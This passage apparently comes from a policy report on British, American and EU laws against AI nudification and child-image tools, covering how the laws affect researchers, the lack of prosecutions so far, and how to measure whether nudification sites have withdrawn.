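Laws against tools can also make research riskier. Once Britain's child-image offence comes into force, a university researcher who downloads an altered model to study it could be guilty of possession. The offence has defences for police work, intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but no general one for academics. The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", which should reassure people who publish general-purpose models. It also says the testing scheme can authorize suitable organizations, but researchers can't use the scheme until it opens, and its fees and conditions could still exclude small groups.

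### Whether tools have disappeared

Mai and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, there had been no prosecutions under the British or American laws against image generators. Britain's adult offence had been in force for less than five months by then. Minnesota could enforce its law for about two months before the appeals court intervened. The EU's ban on nudification systems began to apply only in the first week of December, so any effect on the supply of these services is not yet visible.

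Britain has a baseline for measuring the effect of the adult offence. On 1 April 2026, about three months before the offence took effect, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 of 181 nudification sites from Britain. Repeating that check with the same list, and adding new sites, would show whether operators had withdrawn or merely changed addresses. It would not show whether they left because of the offence or because of pressure from regulators and suppliers. Sites blocked in Britain but open elsewhere would be clearer evidence that British law was the cause.
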